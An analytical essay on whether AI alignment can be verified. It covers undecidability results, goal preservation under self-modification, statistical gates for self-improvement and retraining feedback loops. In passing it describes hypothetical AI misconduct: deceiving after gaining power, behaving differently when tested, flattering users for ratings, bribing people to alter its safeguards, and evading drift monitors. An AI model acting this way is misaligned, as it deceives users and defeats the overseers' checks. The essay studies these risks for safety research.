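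Agents bring back the problem, because they call the model in a loop that may never end. Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final set of states after a fixed number of steps in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of their paper. They want the number of steps to be small enough to check, such as 2⁸⁰ rather than 2^1,000,000. Even 2⁸⁰ checks would take about two weeks at 10¹⁸ per second.

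A program's behaviour can be decidable without forcing the program to halt. A deterministic program with M bits of memory and no outside input has only 2^M states, so it must repeat one within 2^M steps and then cycle for ever. Its whole future is therefore decidable even if it never halts. The counter that forces a halt makes the check shorter. The judge must also assess whole sequences of actions, because outputs that are acceptable individually can add up to harm.

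### Safety across self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that finiteness helps only with one fixed configuration. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that if a logical language has at least one symbol for a relation between two things, no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that hold in every finite structure. So no algorithm can certify every safety property across all finite machines. But these machines can be of any finite size. If the designer fixes a maximum memory, only finitely many configurations remain and the question is decidable again, though Gumbau Mezquita is right that the check may be infeasible.

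His main theorem is about an update rule Φ that turns each program x into a successor Φ(x). It has four premises:

- Φ is computable and gives every program a successor.
- What the successor computes depends only on what x computes, and not on how its code is written.
- A program that never gives any output lacks the safety property P, and so does its successor.
- At least one program with P has a successor without it.

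Under these premises, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) match on P, meaning that both have it or both lack it. The proof applies Rice's theorem, treating this match as a property of what x computes.

The second premise excludes ordinary training. In many networks, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the outputs unchanged, but the same training step affects the two versions differently. The third premise is odd for a safety property, since a program that outputs nothing would normally count as safe. That premise isn't essential, because Rice's theorem needs only one program that agrees with its successor and one that doesn't.

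Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even when a system is known to be safe, no algorithm can tell whether its successor will be. This doesn't follow from the theorem, and his own example contradicts it. In that example, P means "answers every input", and the update leaves a program that can answer no input except 0. Every program with P loses it at the next step, so for these programs an algorithm that always predicts the loss is always right. No algorithm can decide in general whether the current program has P, but the conclusion takes that as known. The conclusion is true for some other update rules. For example, if the successor does harm exactly when the current program would halt on input 0, knowing that the current program is harmless doesn't settle whether it would halt.

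Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate. An assistant that answers from a table and adds one pre-approved answer every week is a counterexample. It never stops changing, but induction proves that all its answers remain approved. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the update rule avoids the theorem but sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. The important question is how much capacity a designer would have to give up, and computability theory doesn't answer it.

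The paper argues further that a supervisor has to be as general as the system it checks, so that it needs a supervisor in turn. That is true if the supervisor has to work out the system's behaviour unaided. If the system has to supply a proof, a much simpler program can check it. (What a system can prove about itself is a separate problem.)

### What finite testing can't establish

Gumbau Mezquita's last theorem is about a verifier that checks a system's behaviour on only a finite set of inputs at each stage. If the verifier passes every system that behaves correctly on those inputs, then there is a sequence of systems that all pass, even though each one misbehaves on some other input.

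The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes a similar argument in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American in January 2025. He compares two rules: "tell humans the truth", and "tell humans the truth until I gain power at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie". All data from before that date fit both rules equally well, and the same would be true of a later date. In the abstract of his academic paper on PhilPeople, he argues that infinitely many such misaligned rules fit the evidence for every aligned one. He assumes that researchers must interpret what a language model has learned largely from its outputs and network activity.

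The same reasoning applies to the possibility that gravity might switch off at midnight. The number of alternatives doesn't determine their total probability, even when it is infinite. They could have probabilities of 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, which add up to 1%. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* anticipates the comparison with gravity and answers that simple explanations may be safe to assume for nature but not for language models, whose training can have complex unintended effects. That is a fair reason to give some of the alternatives more weight, especially if a model can recognise a test, but it is a claim about how training works and needs its own evidence.

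Arvan is right that tests alone cannot prove that a system will never fail. If 3,000 randomly chosen tests show no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1% for inputs drawn in the same way, but this bound does not apply to inputs drawn differently.

A proof isn't limited in this way, because it is derived from the system's rule and not from samples of its behaviour. A few lines of algebra establish the Lorenz system's trapping region for infinitely many starting points. A network with frozen weights is also a known formula, so it cannot follow a rule that switches at midnight if nothing in its input or memory carries information about the date. Proving more detailed facts from the formula is hard, and current tools handle only networks far smaller than leading language models.

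### How a tolerance can restore decidability

The map that simulates a computer stores the hundredth digit of its tape at a scale of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Noise that moves the state by a millionth at every step erases everything beyond about the sixth digit, so the map loses its unlimited memory. Several researchers have proved theorems based on this observation.

Martin Fränzle (1999) studied hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden switches, as a heater with a thermostat does. His method for checking their safety can fail to finish only if a system's safety depends on the complete absence of noise, and such a system would hardly be safe in practice.

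Eugene Asarin and Ahmed Bouajjani (2001) explained the effect for several kinds of system, including piecewise affine maps. A target is reachable *under noise* if some path can reach it however small the errors allowed at each step. If the exact system reaches the target, a simulation will eventually show it. If the target is unreachable under noise, an algorithm can eventually show that by covering the space with finer and finer grids. In a *robust* system, noise doesn't change whether the target is reachable, so one of the two searches must finish, and running both in parallel gives the answer.

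The undecidable cases are those where the exact path misses the target but arbitrarily small errors could make it reach the target. No algorithm can recognise all of these cases in advance, because doing so would settle the original question. This may not matter much to a safety engineer, since such a system should fail the check anyway.

Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas (2012) studied long-run averages and showed that some simple systems have invariant distributions that no algorithm can compute. Adding a small amount of random noise makes them computable. Noise of size ε blurs the state into roughly (1/ε)^d distinguishable cells in d dimensions. With three variables and ε = 0.001, that is a billion cells, or about 30 bits of memory. At the same noise level, the digit-reading network with 50,890 weights would have about 10^152,670 cells if each weight ranged over an interval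 of length 1. The invariant distribution is computable in both cases, but using a grid to compute it is impractical in the second.

These theorems also require noise to reach the part of the system that stores information. Digital computers correct small errors, so noise in their surroundings doesn't change an agent's files or code. The theorems so far suit physical processes and slowly changing weights better than software with a large memory. For such software, the relevant limit is that its memory is finite.

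Allowing a tolerance in the *question* works even without noise. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke (2012) called this *delta-decidability*. Their algorithm takes a tolerance δ and a formula about real numbers in which every variable has a bounded range. If the formula describes a violation of a safety condition, the algorithm returns either that no violation exists or that one exists when the formula is relaxed by δ. The first answer is an exact proof, but the second may be a false alarm.

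In the toy assistant, for example, the Lyapunov function V = 1 − x falls by at least 0.0049 per week when x, the share of honest corrections, is between 0.51 and 0.99. If δ is small enough, the answer to whether V ever falls by less than 0.004 in that range is "no". The share must therefore reach 0.99 within 120 weeks (the true figure is 12), and it stays above that level. The proof leaves out a margin around one half and around 1, because V does not change at those points.

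Allowing small errors helps even when analysing linear systems. No known algorithm decides in every case whether the path of a linear system ever lands exactly on a given plane. *What's Decidable about Discrete Linear Dynamical Systems?* (2022) studies robustness using pseudo-orbits, paths that may contain a small error at every step.

### The cost of an answer

A decidable question may still take too much time or memory to answer. For piecewise affine systems, *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability* (2016) shows that memory need not be the main obstacle. In three dimensions, a grid with precision 2⁻ⁿ has about 2³ⁿ cells, but the algorithm never stores the grid and needs memory proportional to n². The running time can still grow exponentially. Manon Blanc and Olivier Bournez (2024) more generally linked the memory needed to the precision at which a system is robust.

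| Question | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| Is this resting point of n known equations stable? | About n³ operations, unless a growth rate is exactly zero |
| Does the judge approve a network's output for every input of L bits? | 2^L runs by exhaustive testing |
| What does a closed program with M bits of memory do in the long run? | Up to 2^M steps by direct simulation |
| Does this function V fall throughout a bounded region, up to a tolerance? | Exponential in the number of variables, with known methods |
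| Is an arbitrary continuous piecewise affine map in three dimensions globally stable? | No algorithm exists |

This much computation is needed only in the worst case, and a suitable design can avoid it. Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from proven parts, using operations that keep the proof valid. Contractions can be combined in this way. If 1,000 different updates are all contractions with factor 0.99, by the same measure of distance, applying each of them once shrinks distances to about 0.004% of the original or less. The designer can check each update separately, and the result covers every order in which they might occur, including endless sequences.

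## Can a system that rewrites itself be shown to keep its goals?

So far, self-rewriting systems have been shown to keep their goals only in restricted cases. If the designer writes the goal as a fixed formula and the system can't alter the mechanism that checks its rewrites, it can be proved that the rewrites will do no more than a certain amount of harm, as measured by that formula. No theorem yet covers a goal such as being good to people, which the system has to interpret while rewriting the parts of itself that interpret it.

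### The argument of March 2002

Yudkowsky proposed in 2001 that an AI should have "Friendliness", roughly being good to humans, as its top-level goal. Every other goal, including its own survival, would serve that one. *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002) summarises the reasoning that such an AI would modify itself in order to become more Friendly, so its modifications would very probably be Friendly too.

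Goertzel asked what would happen if the AI made a small mistake in one rewrite and became slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. The AI would then aim its next rewrite at the misjudged goal. He thought such a mistake was almost inevitable at some point. He added that the AI's notion of Friendliness might also drift through successful rewrites.

Yudkowsky's argument works for changes that the AI recognises as bad, because its current goals give it a reason to reject them. But those goals may already differ from the ones it started with, and any mistake it misses becomes part of the standard it uses to judge the next rewrite.

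Goertzel (2002) returned to the dispute in an essay that May. He wrote that nobody had a framework for estimating the probability of such failures, so both men were relying on intuition. His own estimate was extremely high, and he thought Yudkowsky's was fairly low. He also expected abstract values to survive rewriting better than a specific one like Friendliness to humans, based on his hypothesis that minds naturally put their most abstract concepts at the top.

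### How errors add up

The disagreement can be stated as a question about one number. Let e be the distance between the current goals and the original ones. Each rewrite adds a new error of 0.01 and multiplies the old error by a factor a:

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + 0.01.

| Effect of a rewrite on earlier error | After 10 rewrites | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it (a = 0.9) | 0.065 | just under 0.1 | just under 0.1 |
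| Preserves it (a = 1) | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |
| Enlarges it by 1% (a = 1.01) | 0.105 | 1.7 | about 21,000 |

After ten rewrites, the last two systems are almost impossible to tell apart, so we could learn little about the long run from a short trial. If a distance of 1 is unacceptable, the system that preserves its errors fails after 100 rewrites and the one that enlarges them fails after 70.

The distances in the table are for errors that all point in the same direction. If the directions are random and independent, the errors partly cancel, and the typical distance after 1,000 rewrites is about 0.3 for a = 1. For a = 1.01 it is still about 1,500, because the early errors grow with later rewrites.

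Yudkowsky's position amounts to saying that a is below 1, but careful checking alone doesn't ensure this. If each version compares its successor only with its own current goals, it can keep the new error small, but it can't detect the error it inherited. That error persists, so a is about 1. For a to be below 1, something has to pull the goals back towards the original ones, such as a stored copy, people who keep correcting the system, or a goal system that happens to have the original goals as an attractor.

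Goertzel suggested that continual contact with friendly humans might be the only way to keep an evolving AI's notion of Friendliness acceptable. People who often interact tend to keep the same definitions of their concepts, and he hoped that an AI in their community would too. He didn't claim this was certain to work.

### Rewriting only after a proof

Another approach is to eliminate the new errors. The Gödel machine, described in Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful. Its initial software contains axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself, what is known about the environment, and a utility function that defines the goal. A proof searcher works through possible proofs until it finds one showing that a particular rewrite would increase expected utility, and the machine then carries out that rewrite.

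The proof has to show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for an alternative, so Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. His overview *2006* (2007) adds that this holds even for rewrites that destroy the proof searcher, because the machine makes such a rewrite only if it has proved that it will gain from it.

This protects whatever utility function the designer supplied. If the function counted users' thumbs-up ratings, the machine would keep pursuing ratings through every rewrite, including by flattering users. Goertzel's misjudgement could occur before the machine starts, when someone tries to turn "being good to people" into a formula.

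The proofs also depend on the axioms about the environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent of this kind must assume prior probabilities for its observations. Those assumptions are arbitrary, so proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than statistical estimates. Yudkowsky, however, says in a passage that Goertzel quotes in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010) that he wants proofs only about what happens inside the computer. They would show that the AI tries to maximise a given goal function according to its beliefs, and that it preserves this property as it modifies itself.

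### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Even a proof confined to the computer is difficult when the successor also reasons by proof. Suppose agent A is to hand over to a faster agent B, and both reason in the same formal system T. B acts only after proving that its action serves the goal. A can't inspect all of B's future proofs, so to approve B in advance it needs a general principle that whatever T proves is true.

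Löb's theorem prevents T from supplying that principle. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, if T proves "if X is provable in T, then X", then T proves X. This applies to any T that contains ordinary arithmetic. If T could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable in T, then 0 = 1", it would therefore prove the false statement 0 = 1, so a consistent T can't prove that everything it proves is true.

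T can prove that a weaker system is sound, but this justifies only a limited number of rewrites. Suppose we start with ordinary arithmetic and add an axiom saying that everything arithmetic proves is true. We then add a second axiom that says the same about the enlarged system, and continue until there are 100 layers. This system can prove that the one with 99 layers is sound, so A can approve a successor that uses 99 layers. That successor can approve one with 98. After 100 rewrites the chain reaches plain arithmetic, which can't prove that a successor as strong as itself is sound.

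Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out this problem, known as the *Löbian obstacle*, in 2013, along with partial solutions. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), they constructed two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The paper also suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The first agent can then check each proof the second submits, without having to trust the second's reasoning in general. The drawback is that the second agent can never act faster than the first can check.

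Changing the logic is another possibility. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three common assumptions about an agent's beliefs:

- It believes whatever follows from its beliefs by simple inference.
- If it believes something, it believes that it believes it.
- It believes every theorem of its logic.

These assumptions make several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent when combined with sentences that refer to the agent's own beliefs. The paper presents two logics that avoid this inconsistency while keeping a defensible model of human-like belief.

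Löb's theorem rules out one way of proving that goals won't drift, but it doesn't imply that they will. An agent can avoid this obstacle by trusting its successor on strong evidence instead of proof, much as people rely on mathematics without a proof that it is consistent. But evidence leaves some chance of error at each handover, so we still have to ask whether those chances accumulate.

### An outside judge

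In 2010 Goertzel proposed placing a fixed "goal evaluator" outside the system to score each possible future, including the system's own future internal states. The system could replace its operating program, the program that predicts consequences and the program that searches for improvements, but not the evaluator, the test of the prediction program or the top-level procedure that selects new programs. The system's goal would include keeping this arrangement in place.

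He conjectured that such a system would provably keep its goals if the evaluator worked correctly and nobody interfered with the hardware. He started a proof but didn't publish one. The arrangement partly answers his 2002 objection, because the same evaluator judges every version, so an earlier mistake doesn't become the standard for the next rewrite. However, he thought the hard problem was building an evaluator that updates the goals as the world changes while preserving their "spirit", which he called very subjective.

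By 2024 Goertzel had become sceptical of making parts of a system immutable. In his paper on metagoals, he argues that a system with some immutable and some adaptable parts will often find ways around the immutable ones, and might persuade or bribe people or other machines to change them. He proposes giving the system an additional goal about how its goals may change.

### Goertzel's contraction argument

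The basic version of this *metagoal* asks each change of goals to be smaller than the last. If G(t) stands for the goals at time t, d for a measure of distance between goals, and N for the interval between comparisons, the requirement is

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c·d(G(t), G(t−N)), with c below 1.

If a system always met this requirement, each change to its goals would be at most c times the size of the one before, so a first change of size D would limit the total drift to D/(1 − c). With c = 0.9 and a first change of 0.01, the goals would never move more than 0.1 from where they started. With a first change of 1, they could move by almost 10 before settling. Convergence therefore preserves the original goals only if the early rewrites are small.

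Goertzel expects the system to comply only approximately with the metagoal, its goals settling into small fluctuations. He compares the system to a damped oscillator that receives random kicks, with the metagoal providing the damping. But a damped oscillator also has a spring that pulls it back to a fixed point, while the metagoal only opposes movement and doesn't pull the goals back to where they began. A particle with friction and random kicks but no spring, such as a grain of pollen in water, wanders without limit.

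In the second part of the argument, Goertzel describes the state of the whole system by a probability distribution. A rule, F, updates this distribution from one long interval to the next. He argues that the metagoal makes F a contraction on average, and that the system therefore approaches a single stable distribution from any starting point, by the fixed-point theorem for contractions.

The metagoal doesn't imply this. Suppose that each rewrite moves the goals half as far as the one before. One system starts at 0 and moves to 0.1, 0.15 and so on towards 0.2. Another starts at 1 and takes the same steps towards 1.2. Both meet the requirement with c = 0.6, but they remain 1 apart, whereas a contraction would bring them together.

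If F were a contraction on the whole space of states, every starting state would lead to the same final distribution, so a system built to help people and a system built to harm them would end up with the same goals. A contraction therefore helps preserve goals only within a region around the original goals. A designer would also have to prove that the system stays in that region and that the fixed point is close to the original goals.

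The assumption would be hard to check. For the toy assistant, a formula gives the factor by which a weekly update shrinks small differences, but for an AI that rewrites itself, there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two sets of goals. Even if someone finds one, sampling can mislead. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 pairs of states end up half as far apart and one pair ends up 1,000 times as far apart. The average factor is then about 1.5, so F isn't a contraction on average, but a test of 100 random pairs has a 90% chance of missing the exception.

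Goertzel lists seven ways his argument could fail, including rare extreme events, a metagoal too weak to outweigh the system's ordinary goals, an unsuitable measure of distance, several competing attractors, and self-modifications that gradually work around the metagoal. He calls his treatment semi-formal and says he wants to bias a system's development, since he considers absolute guarantees unrealistic.

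He also considers versions in which the system may revise the metagoal and the measure of distance. These can fail in another way. If the system revises the measure to give some kinds of change little weight, it can record ever smaller changes while its goals keep moving. The metagoal also requires revisions of the measure to shrink, but the system judges this by the measure it is revising.

A looser metagoal only limits how much the goals may change in each interval. A limit of 0.01 still allows a total change of 10 after 1,000 intervals. Goertzel supports this version with Schauder's theorem, by which a continuous map of a suitable set into itself has a fixed point. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will approach that point. For example, if a system switches between two goals at every step, a 50–50 distribution over the goals stays the same, but a system that is certain to start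 with the first goal alternates for ever.

### Agents that are almost rational

All these arguments assume an agent that carries out its intentions fairly well. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that being able to modify itself is harmless for a perfectly rational agent that judges the future by its current goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), by Tětek and colleagues, examines whether this result still holds when the agent has small imperfections.

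In one model of self-modifying agents, whether misalignment grows over time depends on the kind of imperfection the agent has. If its values are slightly wrong, its picture of the world is inaccurate, or it discounts the future at the wrong rate, the resulting misalignment doesn't increase. But if the agent sometimes chooses an action slightly worse than the best one, the misalignment can grow exponentially.

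Discounting explains how a small tolerance can permit a large loss. Suppose an agent values each step 1% less than the one before and accepts any action whose total value is within 0.01 of the best. A rewrite that will lose 1 unit of value after 460 steps reduces the total value today by only about 0.01, because 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.01, so the agent may accept it. If the loss comes after 920 steps, the agent might accept a loss of about 100 units. The acceptable loss keeps growing with the delay until it reaches the most that the agent could lose.

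This makes Goertzel's worry more precise. A small error in an agent's values can stay small if the agent protects those values. Accepting rewrites carelessly is more dangerous, because a rewrite can change every later decision.

### When a self-modifying learner can still learn

A system that rewrites itself can also damage its ability to learn, including its ability to learn what people want. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study a learner that may change the kinds of prediction rule it can use. They measure the flexibility of a family of rules by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. A very flexible family can fit any small data set, including its noise, so success on past data is weak evidence of success on new cases.

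According to one theorem, a learner that modifies itself keeps a guarantee of learning from a finite amount of data, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if the family of all rules it could reach through its own modifications has a finite VC dimension. For example, a learner that separates two classes with a polynomial of degree d has a VC dimension of d + 1. If it may raise the degree whenever that improves its fit, each step can look sensible, but the dimension has no limit and the guarantee is lost.

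The theorem assumes that all examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the error on each example is bounded, and that the learner modifies one aspect of itself at a time. A deployed assistant violates the first assumption if its answers change what users ask next.

Wang and colleagues also propose two conditions for accepting a modification. The new family of rules must lie within a limit K fixed in advance, and the error on separate validation data must fall by more than 2ε + τ. The term ε bounds the difference between measured and true error for every rule in the permitted family, and τ is the required improvement. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ.

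This also limits the number of modifications. If the error starts at 30%, the best achievable error is 10% and τ is one percentage point, the learner can accept at most 20 modifications. The protection requires a lot of validation data, because ε shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. Ignoring constant factors, a family with K = 100 needs about a million examples to bring ε down to 1%.

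The guarantee holds only if the learner can't weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a regress, since a gate that controls changes to the gates needs protection too, and they don't claim to have solved it. The theorem also doesn't cover the learner's goals, so a system could remain an excellent learner while learning to flatter.

### Testing each rewrite

Most rewrites of real systems will come with test results instead of proofs, so each acceptance carries some risk. If each of 500 rewrites has an independent 1% chance of being a mistake, the chance of no mistake at all is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The total risk can stay small for ever if the permitted risk falls quickly enough. Let the kth test have an error probability of at most

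δ/(k(k + 1)) = δ/k − δ/(k + 1).

When these terms are added, the intermediate parts cancel and the total is at most δ, however many tests there are. If δ is 5%, the first test may have at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, and the hundredth about one in 200,000.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a method for self-modification, replacing Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. The system proposes a candidate, freezes it, and compares it with the current version on newly drawn examples. Let U be the expected score on a declared set of tasks. Each test has a permitted risk of accepting a candidate that fails to increase U. If every test stays within its permitted risk, given everything that happened before it, and the permitted risks add up to at most δ, the probability of ever accepting such a candidate is at most δ. The proof adds the risks, so the tests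 don't have to be independent. As long as the definition of U doesn't change, the probability that U never falls is at least 1 − δ.

The system may not change the evaluator, the testing code, the access to test data or the record of how much of the allowed risk has been used. Wu and colleagues put these in a protected layer and describe the result as self-modification within a boundary. Any change to that layer needs a separate justification.

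A stricter test needs modestly more evidence. By Wu and colleagues' formula for one simple test, about 240,000 paired examples are enough for a 90% chance of accepting a true improvement of one percentage point at the first test, and about 500,000 are enough at the hundredth. The size of the improvement matters far more, because an improvement one tenth as large takes 100 times as many examples. A mature system that can find only small improvements may therefore reject almost all of them. The theorem permits this because rejecting every change also avoids the bad ones.

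Wu and colleagues tested acceptance rules on a numerical problem, choosing how finely to divide an interval when computing an integral. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs at one of the two accuracy settings, a rule that accepted any candidate with a better score on eight examples made at least one change that brought no improvement. In their demonstration with a real image classifier, the system made only two attempts. It accepted the first candidate, trained a second from it, and rejected the second. Wu and colleagues say the demonstration shows that the procedure can run, but doesn't measure the error rate over a long sequence.

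Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, accept more risk to keep more improvements. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected *share* of accepted updates that are unacceptably harmful. They tested it on agents that revise their own prompts, tools and procedures while the underlying language model stays fixed. On average, 45.59% of accepted updates were actually inferior under a rule that accepted every update with a higher validation score, compared with 2.78% under TRUST.

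A limit on the share suits a system that can later undo its mistakes. It suits goals less well, because one update that makes the system hide its mistakes could do more damage than all the others combined. The guarantee also assumes that a chosen correction is large enough to offset the bias from reusing validation examples.

Under TRUST, too, an update counts as unacceptable only if it lowers the score by at least a set margin. With a margin of one percentage point, 50 accepted updates that each lowered the score by 0.9 points would lower it by 45 points in total, though none would count as unacceptable. Wu and colleagues note that earlier research on medical prediction models studied this kind of decline as "bio-creep". It is the same kind of drift that Goertzel described, but in a test score. Little of it occurred in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where the largest fall from a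 previous peak averaged 0.047 points.

### Do the tests cover goals?

The guarantees of the Statistical Gödel Machine and TRUST apply to a score, and two systems with different goals can have the same score. If the score measured how often an assistant corrects mistaken users, the Statistical Gödel Machine's theorem could guarantee, with 95% probability, that this rate would not fall for questions drawn from the declared distribution. The guarantee would not cover new kinds of question that a more capable assistant meets, or an assistant that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

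*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure goals more directly with a "Goal Drift Index". The index compares a system's current answer with its first in meaning, vocabulary, format, and the statistical distribution of its recent outputs. It combines the four comparisons using weights learned from a small set of human-labelled examples. The process stops if the index passes 0.44, if quality no longer improves, if the risk of losing earlier gains is too high, or if an answer meets none of its explicit constraints.

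They applied this to 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness. Quality rose by 18.3% in programming but only 3.8% in truthfulness. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.35, below the threshold, yet there were 170 violations of the constraints, all in the truthfulness tasks and more than half of them fabrications.

The index measures changes in answers, which are only indirect evidence of goals. A corrected program may look very different from the first attempt even though its aim is the same, and adding the word "not" can reverse a safety instruction while barely changing the text. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index can't detect goals that were wrong from the start and may fail against a system that tries to evade it.

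The experiment is also a weak test of self-modification. The model, Qwen3-8B, received feedback in a new prompt and revised its answer for up to 20 cycles. The procedure, as described, doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't show whether changed goals would guide later changes. The paper's results also conflict in places. It gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%.

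Its long-run bounds don't close the gap. In one proposition, expected drift grows at most with the square root of the number of cycles if changes in quality are independent and average zero. But the proof adds up the *sizes* of the changes, which don't cancel. If the changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, their sizes add up to about 8 after 1,000 cycles, whereas the square-root rule gives about 0.3. Another proposition shows that drift converges, but only by assuming that each cycle shrinks earlier drift, which was the point in dispute in 2002.

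### Preserving a copy and preserving its meaning

Storing the original goals would give later versions something fixed to compare themselves with. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve detailed goals for millions of years or longer, because digital error correction can keep information intact almost indefinitely.

Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance p of flipping in a year. If a machine keeps three copies and resets them to the majority value every year, the chance of losing the bit in a given year is p²(3 − 2p), or about three in a trillion. This is the same majority vote as in the toy assistant, with errors as the minority. With nine copies, five have to flip in the same year, and the chance is about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸. A file of a trillion bits, enough for a model with 27 billion weights, would then have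 about one chance in 8 million of losing any bit in a billion years. The calculation assumes that errors strike the copies independently and that the machines keep running.

A system can copy a goal exactly and still change what the goal means. Goertzel made this point in March 2002 about an AI that tries to keep its concept of Friendliness fixed. Because a concept gets its meaning from its connections to other concepts, the AI could keep the label but change everything it refers to. For example, a stored instruction to "be honest with users" constrains a later system very little if that system has a different idea of who counts as a user or what counts as honesty.

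Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose solving this problem by storing the whole mind that understood the goal. Later systems could restart the original AI and ask it whether a planned rewrite is faithful to its intentions. Each consultation would begin from the same stored state, so a mistaken answer in one wouldn't change the AI consulted in the next. In the calculation of accumulated error, this could bring the factor a below 1.

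The original AI would still have to understand the question. A much more capable successor's plan might involve ideas the original has never met, and the original might have to rely on the successor's summary. Its answers could then be wrong, or the successor could manipulate them, even if every bit of the original is intact. Error correction would also preserve any fault the original had when stored.

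## When does repeated retraining settle down?

Repeated retraining provably settles down if the training data depend weakly enough on the model, or if enough correct information keeps arriving from outside. The proofs cover simple models, and none covers a large language model in everyday use.

A retrained model influences its own changes, though unlike a self-modifying system, it doesn't select them. People react to the deployed model, and their reactions become part of its next training data.

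### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. If the model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains the model on defaults that its higher rates helped to cause.

Their simplest worked example uses a biased coin, but it also fits the bank. Suppose half of all borrowers belong to a risky group and half to a safe one. The model predicts that a share 0.5 + θ of the risky group and 0.5 − θ of the safe group will default. The true shares are 0.5 + m and 0.5 − m, where m = 0.1 + 0.3θ. The 0.1 is a difference that exists anyway, and the 0.3θ comes from the interest rates. Retraining sets the new θ to the m that the old model produced:

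θ → 0.1 + 0.3θ.

Starting from zero, θ moves to 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139, and approaches 0.143. At that value, the predictions match the outcomes, and retraining would return the same model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*.

The stable model doesn't have the lowest error. If the bank measures each model's squared error on the data that model produces, the best θ is 0.25. That model predicts that 75% of the risky group will default, when 67.5% actually do. Its error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.225 against 0.230), because the higher interest rates widen the gap between the two groups' default rates and so make individual outcomes easier to predict. The higher rates also leave the risky group worse off, since only 64.3% of them default under the stable model.

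### The convergence theorem

Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying the model θ. The theorem uses three numbers:

- The *data sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models are a distance r apart, their data distributions are at most εr apart. The distance between distributions is the *earth mover's distance*, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
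- The *smoothness* β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model changes.
- The *strong convexity* γ is a minimum curvature. The loss must curve upwards at least this much in every direction, so it has one clear minimum and no flat valleys.

If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point.

The proof compares two deployed models a distance r apart. Their data differ by at most εr, so the slopes of the two retraining problems differ by at most βεr at any point. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the two minima are at most βεr/γ apart. Retraining is therefore a contraction when εβ/γ is below 1, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining converges to a single model. After 20 rounds, at most about 1% of the initial distance remains if the ratio is 0.8, and at most about 82% if it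 is 0.99.

According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the three assumptions fails. Deep networks don't meet the convexity assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to the weights of a language model. The theorem also assumes that the developer finds the exact minimum each time, although Perdomo and colleagues also analyse single gradient steps and finite samples.

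A less obvious assumption is that the map D stays fixed, so that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. People who have used an assistant for a year may react to it differently from new users, even if the assistant is identical. In that case the state includes the users' habits, and a theorem about the model alone doesn't cover the whole system.

Developers could at least estimate the sensitivity. A company like Cursor, which retrains its coding agent on users' reactions every few hours, could give two versions to randomly chosen users and compare the resulting data. This would miss slow changes in users' habits and effects that spread between users.

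Even when the theorem applies, the stable model may be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which a ratio between 0.5 and 1 makes retraining converge to the model with the *highest* loss on the data it produces. In a simple case of this kind, each round multiplies θ by the ratio r, and the deployed model's loss is proportional to (1 − 2r)θ² plus a constant. With r = 0.8, θ shrinks towards zero and the loss rises every round. The developer would see smaller changes between versions and could mistake this for a sign that retraining was working.

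### Above the threshold

Retraining can still converge when the ratio is above 1, because the theorem allows for the worst case. Whether slower updates would help depends on the direction of the feedback.

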